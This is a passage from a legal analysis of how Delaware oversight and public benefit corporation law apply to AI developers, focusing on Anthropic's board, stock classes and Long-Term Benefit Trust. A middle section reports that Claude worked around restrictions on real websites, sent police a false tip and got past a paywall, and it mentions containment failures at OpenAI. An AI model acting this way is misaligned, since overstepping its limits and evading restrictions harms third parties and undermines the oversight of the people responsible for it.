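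Meson argues more broadly that Delaware's duty of oversight fills the gap left by Congress, which has passed no general AI law. He is probably right about reporting systems. A company whose main product is AI needs some way of telling its board about dangerous models, whatever the statutes say. The duty is less likely to fill the gap when a board receives a warning and decides to go ahead. Zurn's test includes corporate trauma as well as lawbreaking, but a stockholder who relied on trauma alone would be asking a Delaware court to do something new.

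### When breaking the law would pay

The ban on knowingly breaking the law for profit applies even when the fine is tiny compared with the gain.

The best-known case is *In re Massey Energy* (2011). An explosion at one of the company's coal mines killed 29 miners in 2010. Stockholders alleged that the chief executive, who dominated the board, had knowingly violated mine safety laws to cut costs. The court found the claim plausible and held that directors and officers cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. However, it declined to block Massey's sale to a competitor, and the sale passed the stockholders' claim to the buyer.

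The rule applies only to people who know they are breaking the law. Boeing's stockholders tried to use it in the door plug case, arguing that the board had approved production targets that the company could not safely or legally meet. Zurn rejected this argument because the stockholders had not alleged that the targets themselves broke any law, and because managers had sometimes delayed the targets when problems came up. She also wrote that courts do not infer bad faith from hindsight when directors honestly believed they were acting lawfully.

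That exception could matter a great deal for AI because the safety statutes are new and courts have hardly begun to interpret them. If a board's lawyers advise that a disputed requirement does not apply, the board can usually rely on that advice in good faith, even if a court later disagrees.

### What stockholders can inspect

A stockholder needs detailed facts before she can sue, and she gets many of them from the company's records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets her inspect these records if she has a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing that she has credible grounds to suspect. Since a 2025 amendment, the section has mainly covered formal documents, such as minutes and the papers given to directors, and she usually cannot get emails.

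Gaps in the records can hurt the board. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights Zurn's reasoning in the first Boeing case that if the records a company hands over contain nothing that clears its directors, a court may infer that no such evidence exists. Directors who discussed safety at length but kept no minutes may therefore look as if they never discussed it.

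The emphasis on formal records can also keep warnings from reaching stockholders. If a researcher posts a warning on an internal chat channel and nobody puts it in the board's papers, a stockholder will probably never see it without a leak, a whistleblower or a government investigation.

### Releasing a model despite warnings

Suppose a chief executive releases a model after the company's safety staff have warned in writing that it could cause severe harm. Suppose also that the warning proves correct and the company loses a lot of money, since otherwise there would be nothing to recover. The table shows how an oversight claim would probably turn out.

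| What the board knew and did | Closest case | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had no process for hearing about safety tests | Blue Bell | The claim survives a motion to dismiss |
| It had a process, but the chief executive withheld the warning | McDonald's | The directors are probably safe; the chief executive may owe damages if the company sues |
| It read the warning, ordered more safeguards and approved the release | Boeing's door plug | The court dismisses the claim, even though the safeguards failed |
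| It read the warning and did nothing, but no law forbade the release | SolarWinds | Uncertain; the directors probably win unless the danger was extreme and obvious |
| It knew that the release would break a safety law | Massey | The claim survives, however small the fine |

The duty of oversight would not stop a competent board that wanted to release the model. The board would read the warning, order some safeguards and go ahead. But the duty might improve those safeguards, and it gives the chief executive a reason to show the board the warning.

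Real warnings are often harder to classify. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One version sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the nonprofits that want to halt new models, also cites several containment failures at OpenAI and an incident in which Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

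A stockholder would have little basis for a lawsuit over these incidents so far. Anthropic called their impact minimal, so the company has not suffered much of a loss, and it responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. The two-month delay suggests that its monitoring was slow, but not that it had no monitoring.

The incidents would matter more if something similar happened again, because Anthropic's directors can no longer say they did not know that Claude might act outside its limits on real websites. If they let the company restore internet access without fixing the problem, and Claude then seriously damaged a hospital's systems, a stockholder could point to a close match between the warning and the harm, which Boeing's stockholders could not do. But the incidents would help her little if the disaster were quite different, such as Claude helping someone make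 a biological weapon.

Delaware requires the plaintiff in a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong. The many investors who first bought Anthropic shares when it went public in November 2026 therefore could not bring such a suit over its earlier decisions.

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

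A court would probably treat fears like these as a general warning, because a belief that a model is unsafe does not identify a particular violation or failure. The disagreement among staff would also help directors who sided with the optimists. Still, a director who had read the article could hardly claim they had no reason to ask questions. A signed memo describing exactly how a model had escaped its controls would be much stronger evidence than a news report about how employees felt.

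If the board decided to release such a model anyway, its minutes would become important. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to make someone clearly responsible for the most serious risks, to maintain a process for passing problems upward and fixing them, and to keep a record, made at the time, of how directors engaged with those problems. For a disputed release, good minutes would show that:

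- the directors had received the staff's warning itself, not just the chief executive's summary of it;
- they had questioned at least one person who opposed the release;
- lawyers had checked that the release complied with safety statutes and the company's own framework;
- the directors had explained why they expected the safeguards to work;
- they had decided who would watch for trouble after the release, and what would make them withdraw the model.

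Meson emphasizes that directors do not need to understand how a language model produces its answers. They need to supervise the company's process in good faith. They also need to be careful what they approve, because minutes can also be used against them. Minutes that record a lawyer's advice that a release would be illegal, followed by a vote to release, contain most of what a stockholder would have to prove.

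### Derivative suits over AI

No stockholder is known to have won a derivative suit over AI safety against any developer. Lawyers at Akerman wrote in *Operational AI Washing* (Law360, June 2026) that Delaware courts had not yet issued a final decision applying the duty of oversight to failures in governing AI.

Stockholders have begun to sue over other legal problems with AI. On November 11, 2026, Phil Rosen sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers in a federal court in California. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that he accuses them of "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI models on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar copyright claim against Apple's leaders. All these allegations are unproven.

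An Oklahoma pension fund for law enforcement officers filed an earlier suit against Alphabet's leaders in September, over privacy rather than AI. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) reports that the fund accuses the board of ignoring a long history of violations, including some that led to more than $2 billion in costs over location tracking.

Stockholders have understandably started with copyright and privacy. Statutes already cover both, and companies have paid large sums for violating them, so the plaintiffs can point to legal risks and actual losses. Someone who sued today over the danger of a future AI catastrophe usually couldn't point to either. Even if Rosen wins, Alphabet's board may become more careful about where it gets its training data but not about which models it releases.

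### Whether oversight becomes paperwork

A board can meet the duty of oversight by receiving reports and responding to them, so it may learn to produce a good record instead of good decisions. In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) worry that the documentation requirements in the European Union's AI Act could turn oversight into what the scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which audits replace judgment. They argue that courts should keep deferring to directors only where AI tools inform human judgment rather than replace it, because the business judgment rule would otherwise protect "abdication" instead of discretion.

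Montagnani and Passador write about companies that use AI to make decisions, not about developers. But a developer's board could have the same problem, especially if the company's own models help write the safety reports the board reads.

The door plug case gives the objection some support, because the reports Boeing's directors received did more to protect them from liability than to protect passengers. The reports covered almost every major risk in the company's factories, yet the workers who closed the door plug made no record of removing the bolts and skipped the quality inspection.

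In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest in reply that good documentation can make people deal with risks they would prefer to ignore. They cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures hid a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. But they also cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that nuclear operators can reduce their liability, and get insurance more easily, by documenting serious work on safety. They want AI developers to record the trade-offs they make and why, which is harder to do without thinking than ticking off completed tests.

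This reply is plausible, but Delaware courts will do little to put it into practice. They ask whether directors acted in bad faith, so they rarely need to decide whether a process that looks careful made a product safer. Insurers have more reason to examine that question, since they paid for Boeing's settlement.

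## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance

Courts ruled against Henry Ford and the founders of craigslist because they seemed to put other goals ahead of stockholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic or OpenAI's commercial arm, may do this openly. PBC status gives a board more freedom to be cautious than an ordinary company's board, but does little to make it use that freedom.

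### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter (sections 361 to 368) describes a PBC as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific benefit. Founders have a wide choice, because a benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

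Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Its first charter, from 2021, had a slightly different goal, humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026). Both versions include developing AI and doing so responsibly, so directors could cite the purpose to support either releasing a powerful model or delaying it.

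Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute does not rank or weight these interests. At an AI developer, the people affected might include users, workers whose jobs the product replaces, patients waiting for a new drug, and bystanders a criminal could harm using the model. Their interests conflict, so almost any decision will help some of them.

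The legal test for a balancing decision is lenient. Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was:

- informed;
- disinterested, although owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict;
- not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The test for whether directors have met their duty to balance is close to the business judgment rule. Directors who fail it still have some protection, because under section 365(c) a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. An exculpation clause can therefore spare directors from paying damages for an honest failure.

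The statute also rules out any duty to members of the public based on their interest in the stated benefit or on the company's effect on them. A person injured with the help of a chatbot might sue the company under tort law but could not sue its directors for giving that person's safety too little weight.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses whether the company has met them. An AI developer could therefore report how many safety papers it published and omit the models it released over its researchers' objections. A PBC does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it.

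### How a PBC differs from a nonprofit and a "B Corp"

A PBC can pay its profits to investors, while a nonprofit has no owners to pay. Latsonas compares a nonprofit to a friend who cycles across Japan to raise money for a library and is not allowed to keep it. If she ran the trip as a PBC, she would also have promised her backers a return, and any money she gave the library would leave less for them.

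| | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Delaware PBC | Delaware nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What directors must serve | Stockholders' interests | A balance of stockholders' money, the people affected and a stated benefit | A charitable purpose |
| Who can usually sue over that duty | Any stockholder | Stockholders who own enough shares | The attorney general and the nonprofit's directors |
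| Whether the board may give up profit for public safety | Only if it expects stockholders to benefit eventually | Yes | Yes, if this serves the purpose |

"B Corp" is a private label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. B Lab can take the label away but cannot enforce directors' legal duties. A company can be a PBC without any certification.

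### Delaying a model and releasing one despite warnings

If Anthropic's board delayed a finished model by six months for safety work, its minutes could record that stockholders would probably never recover the lost money and that the directors accepted the loss to protect the public. Because Anthropic is a PBC, those minutes would be good evidence that the directors had balanced the interests they were supposed to. The same minutes would greatly help a plaintiff suing the directors of Alphabet, which is not a PBC.

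The directors would still have to consider what the delay cost stockholders, but the statute lets them accept any loss that a sensible person could approve. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the stock offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A delay that cost $5 billion would cost about 0.33% of that, so a court would be very unlikely to call it irrational.

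The same test protects a board that releases a model after safety staff have warned in writing that it could cause severe harm. The directors could read the warning, question the staff who wrote it and decide that the release is worth the risk. They might reason that customers will benefit, that the revenue will pay for safety research, and that a less careful rival will otherwise take the lead. A stockholder would have to show that nobody with sound judgment could agree with the decision, which is hard when some of the company's own researchers do.

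A board that looked only at revenue forecasts and never discussed the public would be in a weaker position because it would not have balanced anything, though it could avoid this problem with a short discussion. If the chief executive released the model without telling the board, the directors would have made no balancing decision for section 365(b) to protect, and a stockholder would have to rely on the duty of oversight instead.

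### The first court ruling

A Delaware court has now ruled on a balancing decision, though not one about safety. *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that MPower ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders then gained control through a financing deal. The plaintiffs accepted that the board committee reviewing the deal was independent and disinterested, but claimed that it had still breached its duties (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

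Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case on July 29, 2026. He held that courts cannot review a PBC's sale under the usual rule that directors must seek the highest price, because that rule conflicts with the duty to balance (Cooley, 2026). The board of an AI developer organized as a PBC could therefore accept $57 a share from a careful bidder over $58 from a careless one.

Cook based the dismissal on section 365(b), which the plaintiffs had not overcome. He suggested that courts might examine sales of PBCs more closely than their everyday decisions, under a standard he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but he did not work out what it would involve. The committee's process would probably have met that standard, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

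Latsonas wrote a few weeks later that Delaware courts had not yet defined what the balance requires, and this is still largely true. Under Cook's ruling, directors do not have to maximize the price and their decisions are hard to challenge, but the ruling does not establish how much weight they must give to safety. No court is known to have reviewed a PBC board's decision to release or delay a dangerous product.

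### Whether listing made lawsuits more likely

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

At a company as large as Anthropic, the difference is enormous. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. At that price:

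- **$2 million of stock** is about 24,100 shares ($2,000,000 ÷ $83).
- **2% of the company** is worth about $30 billion (0.02 × $1.5 trillion), or roughly 361 million shares.

Listing therefore cut the required holding by a factor of about 15,000. Before the listing, only a few very large holders, or groups of investors with billions of dollars of stock between them, could sue. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%. Both also do business with Anthropic, so neither seems likely to sue over a profitable but reckless release. Since the listing, many investment funds and some wealthy individuals could qualify alone, and a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could qualify together.

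The $2 million test uses the share price on the day the plaintiffs sue. If a disaster halved Anthropic's share price from $83, they would need about 48,200 shares, twice as many as before. A group that had barely qualified would then have to buy more shares just when it most wanted to sue.

Even the lower threshold is an extra requirement, because Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits at ordinary corporations, as the casebook publisher H2O notes. One share of Alphabet can be enough. The threshold applies only to claims about the duty to balance, so an Anthropic stockholder with a single share could still bring an oversight claim.

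Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could also enforce a PBC's public commitments. That is doubtful for the duty to balance, because section 367 covers all lawsuits over that duty and makes no exception for public officials. The attorney general's power over OpenAI comes mainly through the nonprofit that controls it.

Listing probably made a lawsuit more likely. A hedge fund might complain that the company gave too little weight to stockholders' money when it delayed a release, or a safety group that it gave too little weight to the public when it went ahead with one. The safety group could sell its $2 million of shares later, so its costs would be legal fees and any loss if the price fell. But it would have to buy the shares before the decision it wanted to challenge, because the usual rules for derivative suits still apply.

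Such a plaintiff could not win much. Directors without a conflict of interest would usually owe no damages. A judge might temporarily block a release or order the board to decide again with better information, but the directors could then reach the same decision. A settlement might achieve more, as it did at Boeing, which agreed to add safety expertise to its board. To reach such a settlement, plaintiffs would have to survive a motion to dismiss, which the plaintiffs in the MPower case failed to do.

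### How easily a company can drop the status

In 2023, Elon Musk incorporated xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the stated aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that xAI had to get an outside assessment of its impact every year and publish a report. Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in this respect.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Earlier that year, Musk had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding mission. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found. A summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the expected impact reports, and that Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a PBC in court papers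 in May 2025.

A Delaware company can also drop its PBC status by amending its charter, which normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the stockholders' votes. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on special votes for certain charter amendments. The current version omits that section, which makes it easier to become a PBC or to stop being one.

Anthropic could not give up its public benefit status quietly, as xAI did, because a listed company has to tell its stockholders publicly what they are voting on. Disclosure would not necessarily stop the change, though. Public investors could probably neither force nor block such an amendment, because the founders control the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls the board.

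### Whether the form is worth having

Some legal scholars think the public benefit corporation form adds little to the freedom the business judgment rule already gives ordinary directors. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, adds that a startup can ask its investors to agree in advance not to bring certain claims. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

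These arguments work better for startups than for Anthropic after its listing. People who buy shares on Nasdaq do not sign agreements not to sue, and most do not care whether founders will want their money for future investments. Weiss also acknowledges that such agreements would not protect directors who deliberately sacrificed stockholders' wealth for safety. Ordinary corporate law gives cautious boards the least support in that situation, whereas a PBC's directors have much less to fear.

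Weiss also worries that unusual structures may deter the investors and talent that responsible AI companies need. Anthropic has such a structure, yet its offering raised about $93.5 billion at a price above the expected range. This is strong evidence against the worry, at least for a company that investors badly want to own.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes scholars' doubts that PBC statutes can hold directors to account if they "sell out the stakeholders". Those stakeholders cannot sue, and the stockholders who can must overcome a test that is very deferential to directors. The chapter also argues that much of the pressure for profit at AI companies comes from employees and big technology suppliers with a stake in the company's success. Protecting directors from stockholders' lawsuits does not reduce that pressure.

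Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) can reply that the form still changes what directors think they are supposed to do. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises many large companies, concluded from the MPower ruling that PBC directors "can and must" balance (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). Hart and Zingales suggest that some boards drop social commitments because they wrongly believe the law requires it. If so, a charter that plainly requires otherwise should help. This seems right, but the charter helps only if the directors already wanted to be careful.

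A few listed companies have shown that a PBC can survive on the stock market. Ortutay names the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva is the most informative example because it went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, and its stockholders had to approve its change to a PBC in 2021.

However, all three are much smaller than Anthropic, and selling glasses or insurance seldom forces a board to choose between billions of dollars and public safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing", with companies looking virtuous while they carry on as usual.

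Founders can strengthen the duty through the company's charter. The statute lets a charter treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages even without a conflict of interest. A charter can also require an annual public report and an outside audit against an independent standard. OpenAI's corporate charter has stricter safety terms than the statute requires, but the company accepted them under pressure from two attorneys general.

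## Who can replace the directors at Anthropic

Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, and almost any informed decision satisfies it. Who elects the directors therefore matters more than the wording of that duty in determining whether the company delays or releases a risky model.

Directors have more reason to listen to someone who can remove them than to someone who can only sue, because a person with enough votes can usually replace a director without having to justify it.

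Anthropic divides the power to replace directors mainly between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees have a role in filling four of the seven board seats, but they cannot fill the fourth without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trustees can therefore count on only three votes, although news reports often credit the trust with four seats.

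### Five classes of stock

The table follows Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before its shares began trading. "General matters" are the questions stockholders ordinarily vote on, including the election of any director the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
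| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their Class F share now gives them 50.1% of the general vote, regardless of how much other stock they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 9% of the company for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company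 but the same share of the vote.

A majority of the founders who remain in their company decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Four founders can therefore direct the share today, but two could if only three remained.

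Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also permanently holds the votes attached to two charities' shares, under two agreements described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of Class N stock, which carries no vote in board elections, to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other technology companies. Several of these companies sell chips or computing power to Anthropic and would lose business if Anthropic slowed down, but they cannot use these shares to vote against a cautious director. If any of the seven companies sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A, which does carry a vote.

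### Seven seats on the board

Ortutay explains how Anthropic fills its board:

- **Three seats** belong to directors whom the trust elects by itself.
- **Three seats** belong to directors whom the other stockholders elect, which in practice means the founders.
- **One seat** belongs to a director whom the trust nominates. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove this director.

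This arrangement seems to have weakened the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the charter in force before the listing, the trust elected four directors, with no mention of a committee's consent. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would reduce its special rights, so the trustees presumably agreed to the change, unless an earlier contract obliged them to accept it.

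Nasdaq's rules also helped the founders. The exchange normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, which limits the trust.

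### A vote to stop a release

Suppose the trustees want to stop the release of a finished model and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can't vote at board meetings, so they need four of the seven directors to order the chief executive to hold the model back.

| How the directors divide | Votes to stop | Votes to release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The seventh director joins the trust's three | 4 | 3 | The board stops the release |
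| The seventh director joins the founders' three | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The board gives no order, so the chief executive can go ahead |
| The seventh director joins the trust's side, but one of the trust's three defects | 3 | 4 | The release goes ahead unless the trustees replace the defector in time |

The trustees can fix only the last of these problems by themselves. If one of their three directors sides with the founders, they can elect a replacement and win 4–3. If the seventh director sides with the founders, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove that director. Boards normally appoint their own committees, so the trustees might need a board majority to change the nominating committee, and they would not have one without the seventh director's vote.

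An empty seat also favors the founders. The trustees can refuse to nominate anyone they distrust, but then the best they can get is a tie. Before the listing, as loops points out, the charter let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have settled a 3–3 vote himself.

A tied board vote helps the founders because the company does not need the board's approval for every release. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether its plans for the model are acceptable. They do this under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. If Anthropic instead required a board majority to approve each release, a 3–3 vote would stop the model. That change would give the trustees a veto without giving them another seat.

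The count assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, but they are not supposed to do so automatically. All seven owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and a director who just followed the trustees' instructions would not be exercising judgment. A director elected by the founders might find the safety evidence convincing even if one elected by the trust does not.

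The founders are in a much stronger position if they are the ones who want to be cautious. Amodei could delay a model without asking the board, and the trustees would need four directors to overrule him. The founders could therefore easily choose a six-month delay that others would find hard to impose on them.

### What the trustees can do themselves

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mostly by choosing directors and giving advice.

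The trustees have one direct power over some releases. Anthropic sometimes argues that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already create similar risks. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on that argument, Sharma notes, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the company's risk report, so the directors cannot override the trustees even if they all agree. This could matter a good deal, since a developer in a close race will often be tempted to argue that a rival would release something just as dangerous. But the veto comes from a company policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and it does not cover a release that management defends on other grounds, such as the strength of its safeguards.

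Before the listing, the trustees were also entitled to early warning of some major events. loops gives two examples, Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model and a majority of Anthropic's shares changing hands. A warning would give them time to replace a director before the board voted.

### How others can overrule the trust

Anthropic never made the trust fully independent of its stockholders. Under the original rules, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), stockholders could amend the arrangement with the trustees' consent, or without it if a large enough supermajority agreed. The article calls this power to amend "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time because the company expected to need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

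The listing gave employees a role in these decisions. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company planned to use employees' stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

If the founders need the employees' support, the trust's survival in a bitter dispute could depend on the votes of a few thousand people with valuable stock. Some of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and many reportedly think its strongest internal models are too unsafe to release. But a long delay in releasing models would reduce the value of their shares. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within days, and most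 of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that staff can side with a popular chief executive against the body that is supposed to oversee him. Stokel-Walker notes, however, that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode does not show how employees would vote on a dangerous model.

Class E stock carries a vote, and Rijo reports that employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor. This stops a rival's staff from influencing Anthropic, but it also takes the vote away from a safety researcher who leaves in protest and joins another developer.

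The trust should become stronger if the founders leave. Once the Class F share disappears, the founders' company will no longer dominate the general vote, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. An investor who bought a majority of the voting stock would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors that ordinary stockholders choose.

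### Whom the trustees answer to

In a typical private trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. The mission mentions humanity, but this does not give individual people the right to sue.

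According to Sharma, the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the trust agreement independently. Outside investors can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' Class F share and any stock the trustees own. They must have held it continuously for a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends.

Very few investors could do this. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company. Even if none of that stock carried votes, a tenth of the remainder would be worth about $100 billion at the offering price, roughly as much as all the stock sold in the public offering. An investor who first bought shares in November 2026 would also have to wait until November 2027. By comparison, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue Anthropic's directors over their duty to balance.

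The parties who can most easily sue the trustees have little reason to make them more active. Anthropic and the founders might sue if the trustees interfered too much, but would be unlikely to if the trustees approved everything management wanted. A trustee could sue the others for neglecting the mission, but that would require a disagreement among the trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

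The trustees' character therefore matters a great deal. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts". He also pointed out that the founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

### The arguments over the design

Anthropic's main argument for the trust is that it helps correct a weakness of the public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them the same incentives as the public. Trustees who own no stake in the company can supply some of that accountability, because they gain nothing from an early release and directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to care what the trustees think.

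The company defends the founders' voting power on different grounds. According to KSL, it described them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their voting power is an advantage if they are careful, because an activist fund could buy every share on the market and still not force them to release a model.

There is also a reasonable case for letting someone overrule the trustees. They choose their own successors, so without an override a foolish or corrupt group could control a very important company indefinitely. Fortune (2026) described a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, partly because a supermajority of investors could end the trust at the time.

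Critics worried from the start that the override would leave the trust with little power. Another LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the trust has to be able to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that the agreement could easily fail to ensure this even if nobody who wrote it meant to sabotage it. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported the voting thresholds for changing the trust but found little else to settle how much power it has.

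These worries were harder to answer because the trust's rules were secret. As late as October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized Anthropic for not disclosing them. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later, which largely resolved that complaint. Critics who suspected the trust was powerless had overstated the problem, since the trustees can replace three directors without anyone's permission. But they were right to ask for the details, because the condition on the fourth seat changes the outcome of the most important votes.

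Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its membership partly supports his objection. In October, Lichtenberg listed four trustees and one vacancy: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have much experience with institutions and public policy, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety. If managers told them that a worrying test result had an innocent explanation, they would probably need outside help to check.

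The design does much more to protect careful founders from impatient investors than to protect the public if the founders are careless. Stavros Gadinis made a similar point when he told Ortutay that trustees who object to management's actions would have to replace directors, and might lack the power to replace most of them.

### Whether the trust has opposed management

The trustees are not known to have blocked a release, removed a director or publicly disagreed with Anthropic's management. This is only weak evidence that they are passive, because they could have changed the founders' minds in private without leaving a public record.

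In 2026, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust had elected a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised, and answered "Kinda". Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026, that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. In May, Jay Kreps, another director appointed by the trust, resigned. According to loops, his seat was still empty on October 7, which meant that the trust had appointed three of the six directors and Amodei had the tie-breaking vote.

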